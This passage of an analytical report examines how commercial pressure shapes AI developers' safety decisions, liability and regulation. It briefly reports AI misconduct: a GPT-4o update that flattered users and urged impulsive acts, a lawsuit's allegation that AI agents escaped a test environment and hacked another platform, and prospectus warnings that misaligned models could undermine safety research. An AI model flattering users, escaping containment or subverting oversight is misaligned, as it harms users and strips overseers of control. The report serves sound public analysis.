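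The trust's designers and Frazier are more hopeful, for different reasons. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* attributes the trustees' independence to their lack of a financial stake. That does set them apart from OpenAI's foundation and from the directors in Jacob Rose's experiment, who felt bound to put shareholders first. Frazier calls Anthropic's structure one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he has seen, but also "a gamble of sorts on the character" of five people. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, who may therefore believe in the mission or trust the founders too much.

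Gadinis puts less weight on the trust. He doubts that it could remove a majority of directors in a dispute, and thinks the publicity of a stock market listing may restrain Anthropic as much as its special shares do. Analysts and journalists will ask questions that a private company could ignore. Bradley, Mao and Zhang found that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, which gives this some support. But a listing also brings earnings forecasts, which Caskey and Ozel linked to more injuries.

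The evidence so far favors the pessimists, but most of it comes from one unusual week in 2023, when OpenAI's directors acted suddenly and gave staff little explanation. A board that had published its safety rules in advance, and could point to a failed test, might have kept the support of more employees. The formal powers are also stronger now, at least at OpenAI, where an attorney general could object if the company ignored its safety committee.

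Those powers would matter most when the people who hold them openly disagree with management, which is hard to predict from a charter. The designated seat at Anthropic could be irrelevant if the trust and the founders always agree on a candidate. If they disagree, the outcome may depend on how a few thousand employees vote on a director who might reduce the value of their shares.

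## What AI developers did when safety cost money

AI developers have had to choose between safety and money many times, and some of those choices are on record. The cost of each choice depends on the company's finances, which became easier to judge when Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026.

### Revenue, losses and computing bills

In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI spent far more than they earned.

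| 2025, in billions of dollars | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.6 | 13.1 |
| Operating costs | 12.7 | 34.0 |
| Operating loss | 8.1 | 20.9 |
| Net loss | 42.0 | 60.4 |

*Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) summarizes the figures Anthropic disclosed to the regulator. OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's figures come from an audited statement that leaked to the writer Ed Zitron and that the Financial Times verified. About $34 billion of Anthropic's net loss is an accounting charge for the increased value of financing that converts into shares.

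Anthropic's finances improved quickly in 2026, but it didn't stay profitable. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half, 14 times the figure a year earlier, and a first quarterly operating profit of $974 million in the spring. Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) cites an amended prospectus that shows an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion over nine months. Third-quarter revenue was therefore about $16.9 billion, with an operating loss of nearly $0.6 billion.

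Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power grew too. They totaled at least $518 billion in the draft prospectus that Almazora describes, and Anthropic must pay about 80% of that whether or not it uses the computers. By the time of the listing, its spending commitments had reached roughly $900 billion. The $70.7 billion due in the first year is slightly more than a full year of revenue at the third quarter's pace, about $68 billion.

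Anthropic can still pay for safety. It had $131 billion on hand before its listing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and the listing raised another $81.3 billion. Unlike the firms in Cohn and Wardlaw's study, it is not short of cash, but it needs to keep growing. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as an admission that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

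OpenAI's obligations are harder to establish. In November 2025 Sam Altman said the company's computing commitments totaled about $1.4 trillion over eight years, more than a hundred times its 2025 revenue. Nearly half of its 2025 costs went to Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI.

Shareholders can now react to each of Anthropic's safety decisions. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita predicts that the share price will fall when such a decision hurts profits, and that investors will then press the company. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow product releases. Employees also have a stake in the share price, because they hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion. Those who aren't founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings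 on the first day of trading, the same fraction that Stein's manager sold in the earlier example of skipped maintenance.

Investors didn't seem to mind Anthropic's caution. The company had warned them that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Two days before trading began, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave a likely share price of $70 to $78, and investors then paid $83.

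### Shorter tests and late reports

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangerous abilities, compared with months for GPT-4, released in 2023. Some testers of o3, a model that reasons through problems step by step, got less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

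OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its checks more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Shorter tests aren't necessarily worse, but METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, also wrote that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple tools. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. No published document shows what OpenAI thought another month of testing would cost, so the evidence for a commercial motive is limited to the testers' accounts and the timing.

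Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its strongest model at the time, in March 2025 without a safety report. It had promised the White House in 2023 to publish such reports for important new models. A short report followed about three weeks later, and outside experts complained that it omitted much of what they needed to judge the risks. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model internally. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its commitments.

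A late report doesn't prove that anyone skipped a test. Writing one costs very little compared with training a model, so Google is very unlikely to have been trying to save money, but waiting for the report would have delayed the release. The manager in Stein's model cuts what investors can't see, whereas anyone could see that this report was missing, so it looks more like Google left it out because it was rushing the release.

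### An update that users preferred

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw it three days later.

In an unusually frank explanation, OpenAI said it had started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another training signal that had limited flattery. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the model did well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial liked the update. None of the tests that could stop a launch measured flattery. OpenAI sided with the users over the testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

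This resembles the output bonuses that Holmstrom and Milgrom warned against, because the ratings recorded whether an answer pleased someone but not whether it was good for them. A company that competes for users has an obvious reason to please them, though nothing in OpenAI's account shows that anyone expected the update to raise revenue. The quick withdrawal also fits Klein and Leffler's model of reputation, because customers could see the fault within days, whereas they couldn't have noticed a slightly higher chance that the model would help someone make a weapon.

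### Safety rules that depend on rivals

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which tests and safeguards must come before it trains or releases a model. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, the same month as the reports of shorter tests. Under the new version, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce that it is adjusting its requirements, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

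Anthropic had included a similar provision in its rules in October 2024, reasoning that if a rival had already created a danger, Anthropic's contribution would add little to it. The reasoning is sound for a single company, but if every developer adopts it, one careless release can lead all the others to loosen their rules.

Anthropic went further in 2026. In its original 2023 framework, it had promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic replaced it with a roadmap of nonbinding goals, regular risk reports, and outside review in certain cases. It also turned some former obligations into recommendations for the whole industry.

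Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that the company wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while competitors raced ahead. In a June report, Anthropic favoured keeping the option of a slowdown open but said it would pause only if its leading competitors verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The newsletter Memorandum objects that everyone in every arms race has reasoned this way.

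The models of races partly support Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. In Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all three. But a promise to pause matters only when pausing would cost the company money, and Anthropic dropped the promise before it had to keep it. Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month, but that timing proves little, because it has raised money so often that most of its decisions fall close to a funding round. The better evidence of commercial pressure is that Anthropic itself gave competition as its reason.

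### Safety staff at OpenAI

Developers also decide how many people and how much computing power to assign to safety. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team researching how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune later reported that the team never received that share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Products and safety research needed the same scarce chips, so this case links a loss for safety to commercial work more directly than most.

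The evidence is much thinner for OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026. The company announced on October 9 that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

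The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, the outside evaluator, was his job, and that the company had objected to how he did it. In a joint letter, the three wrote that the company's messages about the dismissals might discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know, and a company can enforce a reasonable rule more readily against its critics. Neither side has published the messages. No public evidence links the dismissals to a product launch or revenue, and OpenAI wasn't about to sell shares, since Altman had said in September that it was delaying its listing. The dismissals may still affect safety, which depends heavily on what employees are willing to tell outsiders,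 as the DuPont and Boeing cases showed.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current AI isn't reliable enough to choose targets without a human. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

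Anthropic's existing contract with the department was worth up to $200 million. The label put much more revenue at risk, because other military suppliers might also have to drop Anthropic. The company's finance chief told a court in March that the dispute could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. But a divided appeals court upheld the label in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned investors that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

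Anthropic also gained from the dispute. Within days, its Claude app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and the company's revenue grew faster in the following months than ever before. Nobody knows how much faster it would have grown without the label. But Anthropic couldn't have counted on the publicity when it refused, and its managers had good reason to expect a large loss.

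Within hours, OpenAI agreed to supply the department's classified networks and accepted the phrase about lawful purposes that Anthropic had rejected. Altman said that existing law and OpenAI's technical controls would rule out the same two uses. He later conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI won the business without openly giving up the restrictions, but it relied on weaker means of enforcing them.

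### Keeping strong models off the market

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and had about 100 million users two months later. Anthropic may have given up a lot of money by waiting, though its chatbot might not have become as popular.

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to about 50 organizations. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic wanted defenders to repair important systems first, and it offered them up to $100 million of free use. An unauthorized group still got into the model through a contractor's access on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches.

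Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that in November Anthropic stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. He also writes that the company has several times given up revenue "or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission.

It is unclear how much revenue these limits cost. Anthropic told investors that demand for advanced AI would be limited mainly by the supply of computing power. If the company can sell everything its computers produce, it can withhold one model and use the same computers to serve customers of another, losing only the difference in what the two would earn. It can also use the withheld model for its own research. Restricting releases may therefore slow a company's sales without slowing its development of stronger models.

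Anthropic hasn't always held back. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow the release of new capabilities. Later that month, Almazora notes, the company launched Opus 5.5 to compete with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### The six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, is the first and usually the most expensive stage of building it. Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, according to the key passage of the announcement, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No accident or break-in had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial"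 because American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks the delay will matter much less than that. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic put off one training run but did not stop its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks finding better methods, so the run may start late but produce a stronger model than it would have in November.

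The two views imply very different costs. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 46% between the second and third quarters. If that rate continued and the delay set all later growth back by six weeks, revenue at any given time would be about 16% lower, or $2.7 billion a quarter at the third quarter's level. If the delay set growth back by only 2 to 3 days, the loss would be about 1%, or less than $0.2 billion. Neither figure estimates the true cost, because customers may not value the same abilities that forecasters consider dangerous. But the second figure is small for a company with more than $200 billion in hand.

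Lifland expects more from another measure in Amodei's post. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Using its forecasting model, the group estimates that doing this until AI could do nearly all office work would delay that point by about four weeks. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would add 3.5 to 5 months.

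The delay also seems to go beyond what Anthropic had told investors. Mowshowitz took the prospectus to mean that the company would admit outside evaluators on its own but slow down only with the rest of the industry. A month later it slowed down alone. The delay contradicts that position less than it seems to, because Amodei still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", and the six-week delay is shorter than the gap he describes between the leading companies. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leading team likewise gives up its lead to take more safety precautions, but not so many that it falls behind.

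The timing suggests investors may have mattered too. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in a month when it was raising money, and announced the delay soon after the largest share sale in history, when it needed new investors least. Stein's model would predict this order, but two events are far too few to confirm it. The delay began in November, so Anthropic may have decided on it before the sale.

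### What outsiders cannot see

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check whether the delay was real. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Amodei didn't publish the security and alignment standard the next model has to meet, so outsiders won't be able to tell in January whether Anthropic met it or just stopped waiting.

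Outside evaluators now work at Anthropic with roughly the same access as employees, which is an improvement. They could in principle see training plans and test results. But their access depends on the company's consent, and Amodei wants the law to require every developer to grant such access.

The public has no records of the decisions described here comparable to those that investigators obtained from BP and Boeing. Accounts of why OpenAI shortened its tests come from anonymous testers and a company spokesman. Developers also use new models internally before outsiders know about them, so a risky decision may never involve a release.

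The publicly known cases are a biased sample. Companies announce the sacrifices they make for safety, because this helps them recruit staff and reassure governments, while their shortcuts become public mainly through leaks. A company with discontented employees will therefore look worse than an equally careless one with loyal employees.

### Whether the corporate form made a difference

Lévesque, a law professor, compares how Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have behaved and concludes that all three follow the market in the end despite their different legal forms, "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest".

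Taken literally, that claim is too strong, because Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a clear counterexample. Lévesque might reply that Anthropic's principles are part of its brand, so refusing the Pentagon served its long-term financial interest. The State of AI similarly argues that warning about AI while building it has been good for Anthropic's business. But if every costly decision counts as marketing, no decision could show that a company put something else ahead of profit. A fairer test is what managers could expect when they decided, and in February 2026 Anthropic's managers faced an angry government and a possible loss of billions.

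Mowshowitz (2026), a critic who wants much more caution, gives a more accurate description in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

A weaker version of Lévesque's conclusion holds up better, namely that you can predict little about what a company will do from its legal form. OpenAI and Anthropic were both public benefit corporations in February 2026, and they gave the Pentagon opposite answers. Google, an ordinary corporation, had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons a year earlier. But before ChatGPT, Google had been more cautious than OpenAI, which a nonprofit controlled. Google kept a capable chatbot from the public, partly for fear of what it might say, while OpenAI released one. Weeks later, with the same owners and legal form but a new rival, Google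 planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept, according to the New York Times.

Anthropic's record shows a similar influence. It removed its promise to pause on February 24, 2026, and rejected the Pentagon's terms two days later, with the same founders, investors and trustees in place on both days. Refusing the Pentagon put revenue at risk but didn't slow the development of new models, whereas keeping the promise could one day have meant withdrawing from the competition to build them. Most of the evidence since then fits this distinction. Anthropic has limited what it sells more readily than what it trains, and its one known training delay was short. The State of AI cites Coxon, a former employee who joined in 2026 because of the company's reputation for safety. He told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving.

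Shareholder pressure may still have played a part. Staying at the frontier takes hundreds of billions of dollars, and a company that fell behind would find it harder to raise more, so a manager who fears losing the race will usually make the same decision as one who fears losing investors.

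## Lawsuits, regulation and investors as checks on AI developers

A developer has a financial reason not to rush a model to market if it will have to pay for the harm the model does. Courts can award damages to victims, regulators can impose fines, and investors can push down the share price. These checks work better when the company bears more of the cost of the harm.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

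In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. They also allege that its systems detected how serious their son's conversations had become but let them continue because the company put engagement first. Their lawyer told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had rushed out a dangerous version of ChatGPT to win the AI race, and that doing so had raised its valuation by hundreds of billions of dollars.

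OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. Causation may be the hardest thing for the families to prove, since courts have often treated suicide as a person's own act, for which nobody else is liable.

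In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, filed the first lawsuit to tie a chatbot to a homicide. According to Fortune (2025), the estate alleges that Sam Altman "personally overrode safety objections" and that Microsoft approved the release although it knew the safety tests had been cut short. If these allegations are true, OpenAI's internal messages may prove them, and a lawsuit can force the company to hand those messages over, as one did with DuPont.

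The cases have moved slowly. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered 13 of them, including Raine's, to be coordinated (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026)) and put them on hold until a trial judge took over. A judge approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers only in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), published on December 1, describes the families as still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

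Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 new complaints against OpenAI in two days of October, eight of them from state attorneys general. Florida had already sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising its products as safe when they weren't, so they may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Iowa added a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. In a case over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

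OpenAI can afford to pay for harms of this kind. If it paid $50 million in each of the 13 coordinated cases, the total of $650 million would be about 5% of its 2025 revenue. The victims can also trace the harm more easily than DuPont's neighbours could, because the chatbot keeps a transcript. Liability should therefore give OpenAI an incentive to make ChatGPT safer for vulnerable users, provided the families have a fair chance of winning. It appears to be doing so already. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, and introduced parental controls a month later.

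The states' claims cite OpenAI's unkept promise of computing power for safety research as part of what they allege was a false appearance of safety. The risk of such lawsuits gives developers a reason to keep their voluntary promises, but it could also discourage them from making new ones.

### Harm too large for damages

Liability works less well against a catastrophe. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its best models could give "meaningful assistance to malicious actors" who want chemical or biological weapons, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that the COVID-19 pandemic would cost the United States about $16 trillion, so an engineered pandemic could plausibly do that much damage.

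Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) puts Anthropic's value at the offer price near $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue. The shares closed 17% higher on their first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which implies a value of about $1.75 trillion. The table shows what a precaution is worth if it lowers the chance of a disaster by 1 in 10,000, assuming Anthropic would certainly be liable and pay at once.

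| Total harm | Value of the precaution to society | Value to Anthropic's shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1 trillion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $16 trillion | $1.6 billion | $175 million at most |

On these assumptions, Anthropic would buy the safety programme that the $20 billion company in the earlier example declined. Liability can therefore deter a wider range of disasters when share prices are high. The incentive stops growing once the harm exceeds $1.75 trillion, and in a $16 trillion disaster the shareholders would bear at most 11 cents of each dollar of harm. If there were only a 20% chance that a court would hold Anthropic liable for what a terrorist did with its model, they would expect to bear about two cents.

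Victims would probably collect much less than $1.75 trillion. Anthropic has a little over $200 billion in hand, and most of the rest of its value comes from expected profits, which a disaster could wipe out. Victims may collect even less from a developer that keeps its AI business in a separate subsidiary, and nobody would be left to sue after a disaster that killed everyone.

### Punitive damages for near misses

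Nobody can collect damages after the worst disasters, so the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts charge developers for the risk of such disasters whenever a similar but smaller accident happens. For instance, a developer whose model helped someone poison a few people would pay for their injuries and for the chance that the same failure might have killed millions. Weil would also impose strict liability for harm from dangerous AI systems and require developers to carry insurance.

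In the earlier example, a company with $20 billion has a 2% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. It could not pay $80 billion of that harm, so the expected unpaid harm is $1.6 billion. Suppose the same weakness also causes four small accidents on average. Punitive damages of $400 million per accident would add the missing $1.6 billion to the company's expected costs. If the $0.5 billion safety programme halves both the number of small accidents and the chance of disaster, its expected saving rises from $0.2 billion to $1 billion, so the company buys it.

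The scheme fails if no smaller, related accidents come before the disaster. A precaution against engineered pandemics may prevent no small accidents, in which case the programme still saves only $0.2 billion. Weil's answer is to concentrate punitive damages on the accidents most closely related to the catastrophic risk, but a court would have to know which those are. It would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and expert witnesses could disagree about that by a factor of a thousand.

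American law is another obstacle. Most states allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil wants them even where the developer was merely unlucky. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. If a small accident did $10 million of harm, a $400 million penalty would be 40 times the compensation. Legislatures could change the states' rules, but not the Supreme Court's limit, because it is based on the Constitution.

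Without such a change, plaintiffs can ask a court to stop the danger instead of making developers pay for it. In November 2026 four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX subsidiaries in California. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for a court order, which doesn't depend on how much a developer owns. The groups say that in July hundreds of AI agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. Under this law, California requires private plaintiffs to show that they themselves lost money or property. The groups will also have to persuade a judge to supervise an entire industry.

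Much of the plaintiffs' case consists of the companies' own warnings, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". Anthropic had told investors that its statements about risk might be used against it in court, and this happened within weeks. DuPont's lawyers taught employees what not to write down. AI developers have been much more open, but they may become less so if plaintiffs routinely quote their frank statements in complaints.

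### Insurers step back

A law can make developers buy insurance only if insurers are willing to sell it. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," could cover.

Some insurers are withdrawing from much smaller risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An insurer can absorb one large claim, but a faulty model may lead thousands of customers to claim on the same day.

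These exclusions mostly affect companies that use AI, not those that develop it. A hospital that can't insure itself against a chatbot's mistakes may demand a safer model or a contract that makes the developer pay for them, but it has no reason to bargain over harm to strangers.

A compulsory scheme might resemble the one for American nuclear power. Since 1957 the law has required reactor operators to carry insurance, and they now share the cost of a large accident, which gives each operator a reason to watch the others. But the law caps the industry's total liability at about $16 billion, so operators have no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. AI developers would probably ask for a cap too, and it would have to be very high to cover the disasters Weil has in mind.

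### Disclosure laws and small fines

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

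New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of their training data and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, though most of this information goes to regulators, not the public.

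The table compares the largest fines with Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which came to about $68 billion a year.

| Law | In force in early December 2026? | Largest fine | Time in which Anthropic earns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Yes, since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act (New York) | No, as signed it starts in January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | 8 or 23 minutes |
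| AI Act (European Union) | Yes, with fines since August 2026 | 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | 18 hours |

The maximum European fine looks small here because it depends on the previous year's revenue, and Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was only $4.6 billion. With revenue of $68 billion, the maximum would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue.

The American fines are too small to change a decision about a launch. Anthropic takes in about $186 million a day. If waiting for a safety report cost it 1% of one day's revenue, it would lose more than California's maximum fine for a single violation. A developer that considered only the fine would publish the report late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro before the law existed.

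The laws may do more through the information they produce. A plaintiff can compare a developer's conduct with its published framework, and an employee who reports a danger has some protection against dismissal. Shapira and Zingales proposed similar reforms after studying DuPont. But SB 53 lets each developer choose most of its own safety rules. A developer can still drop a promise to pause training, as Anthropic did in February 2026, as long as it publishes and explains the change.

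### What Anthropic told its investors

Companies list an investment's risks in a prospectus partly so that buyers can't later sue by claiming they weren't warned. The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic warns that advanced AI might take harmful actions "independently and at scale", and concedes that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have already got round them. Nolan points out that Claude now writes much of Anthropic's code and does much of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it.

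Anthropic reminds buyers on the cover page of its filing that its directors must balance profit against the company's public mission. An investor who buys after reading this has little basis for claiming to have been misled when the company gives up revenue for safety. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that the public benefit status might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic reassured investors too much in the filing by playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices to avoid it.

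Investors weren't deterred. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. The price is little evidence of how likely investors think a catastrophe is. If AI killed everyone, an investor who had avoided Anthropic's shares would be no better off than one who had bought them. Even someone who believed Amodei's 25% could therefore rationally ignore the risk of extinction when choosing between Anthropic and a supermarket chain. Investors have a financial reason to mark down a developer's shares for risks to its profits, but not for a risk that would destroy every other investment too.

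In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objects that the prospectus covers only AI's risks to Anthropic's shareholders. He compares it with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam. The filing mentions people's overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of skills that can follow, although a study found such a loss among Polish doctors. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the risks to everyone else. Delaware already requires public benefit corporations to report to shareholders on how they have served the people they affect, but he finds that Anthropic's reports describe effort rather than results.

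Gadinis expects the stock market listing to make Anthropic more open, and told Ortutay that listed companies answer questions partly to win investors' trust. This only partly answers Chakravorti's objection. Analysts will ask about a danger that might lead to lawsuits or lost customers, but they have little reason to ask about a doctor's fading skills if the hospital keeps paying for Claude. A Public Risk Statement would cover this kind of harm, but a company that wrote its own could leave out anything embarrassing.

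### Shareholder votes on AI

Shareholders of listed companies can also propose resolutions. Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, asked several technology companies to report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI. Its proposal received about 21% of the votes at Microsoft in December 2023 and roughly a sixth at Meta and Alphabet in 2024.

The result at Meta understates support among outside investors. Mark Zuckerberg controlled about 61% of the votes, so if he voted against the proposal, more than two fifths of the other votes were in favour. At Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, nearly four fifths of the votes were against it. Large fund managers often reject such proposals because they think the company already reports enough.

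Even a majority would not have bound the directors, since these resolutions are usually advisory. Investors were also voting on whether to request a report, not on a slower launch or a larger safety budget, so their support is weak evidence that they would accept lower profits. In November 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, stopped ruling on most requests from companies to leave proposals off the ballot, which makes it easier for companies to exclude them. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% is enough to defeat any proposal that goes to a general vote.

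### When slowing down together may be illegal

If rivalry makes developers careless, an agreement to slow down could help more than any fine, but competition law may forbid it. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow AI progress and spend more effort on safety. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed agreement the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers across the country. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they argue that the companies had agreed to make progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce", and that this leaves subscribers with less for their money.

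The suit looks weak on the public evidence. Courts don't treat similar public statements as an agreement without evidence that the companies made commitments to one another. Anthropic also launched a new model later that month. The plaintiffs accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or for an exemption from the law.

But a real agreement would be risky. American law lets the victims of an illegal agreement collect three times their loss. Suppose 50 million subscribers pay $240 a year each, and a joint slowdown makes the service worth 5% less to them. Their loss is $600 million a year, so the companies could owe $1.8 billion for each year of the slowdown. Good intentions might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The judges held that Congress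 had already decided in favour of competition, and that a trade association couldn't excuse itself by arguing that competition was dangerous.

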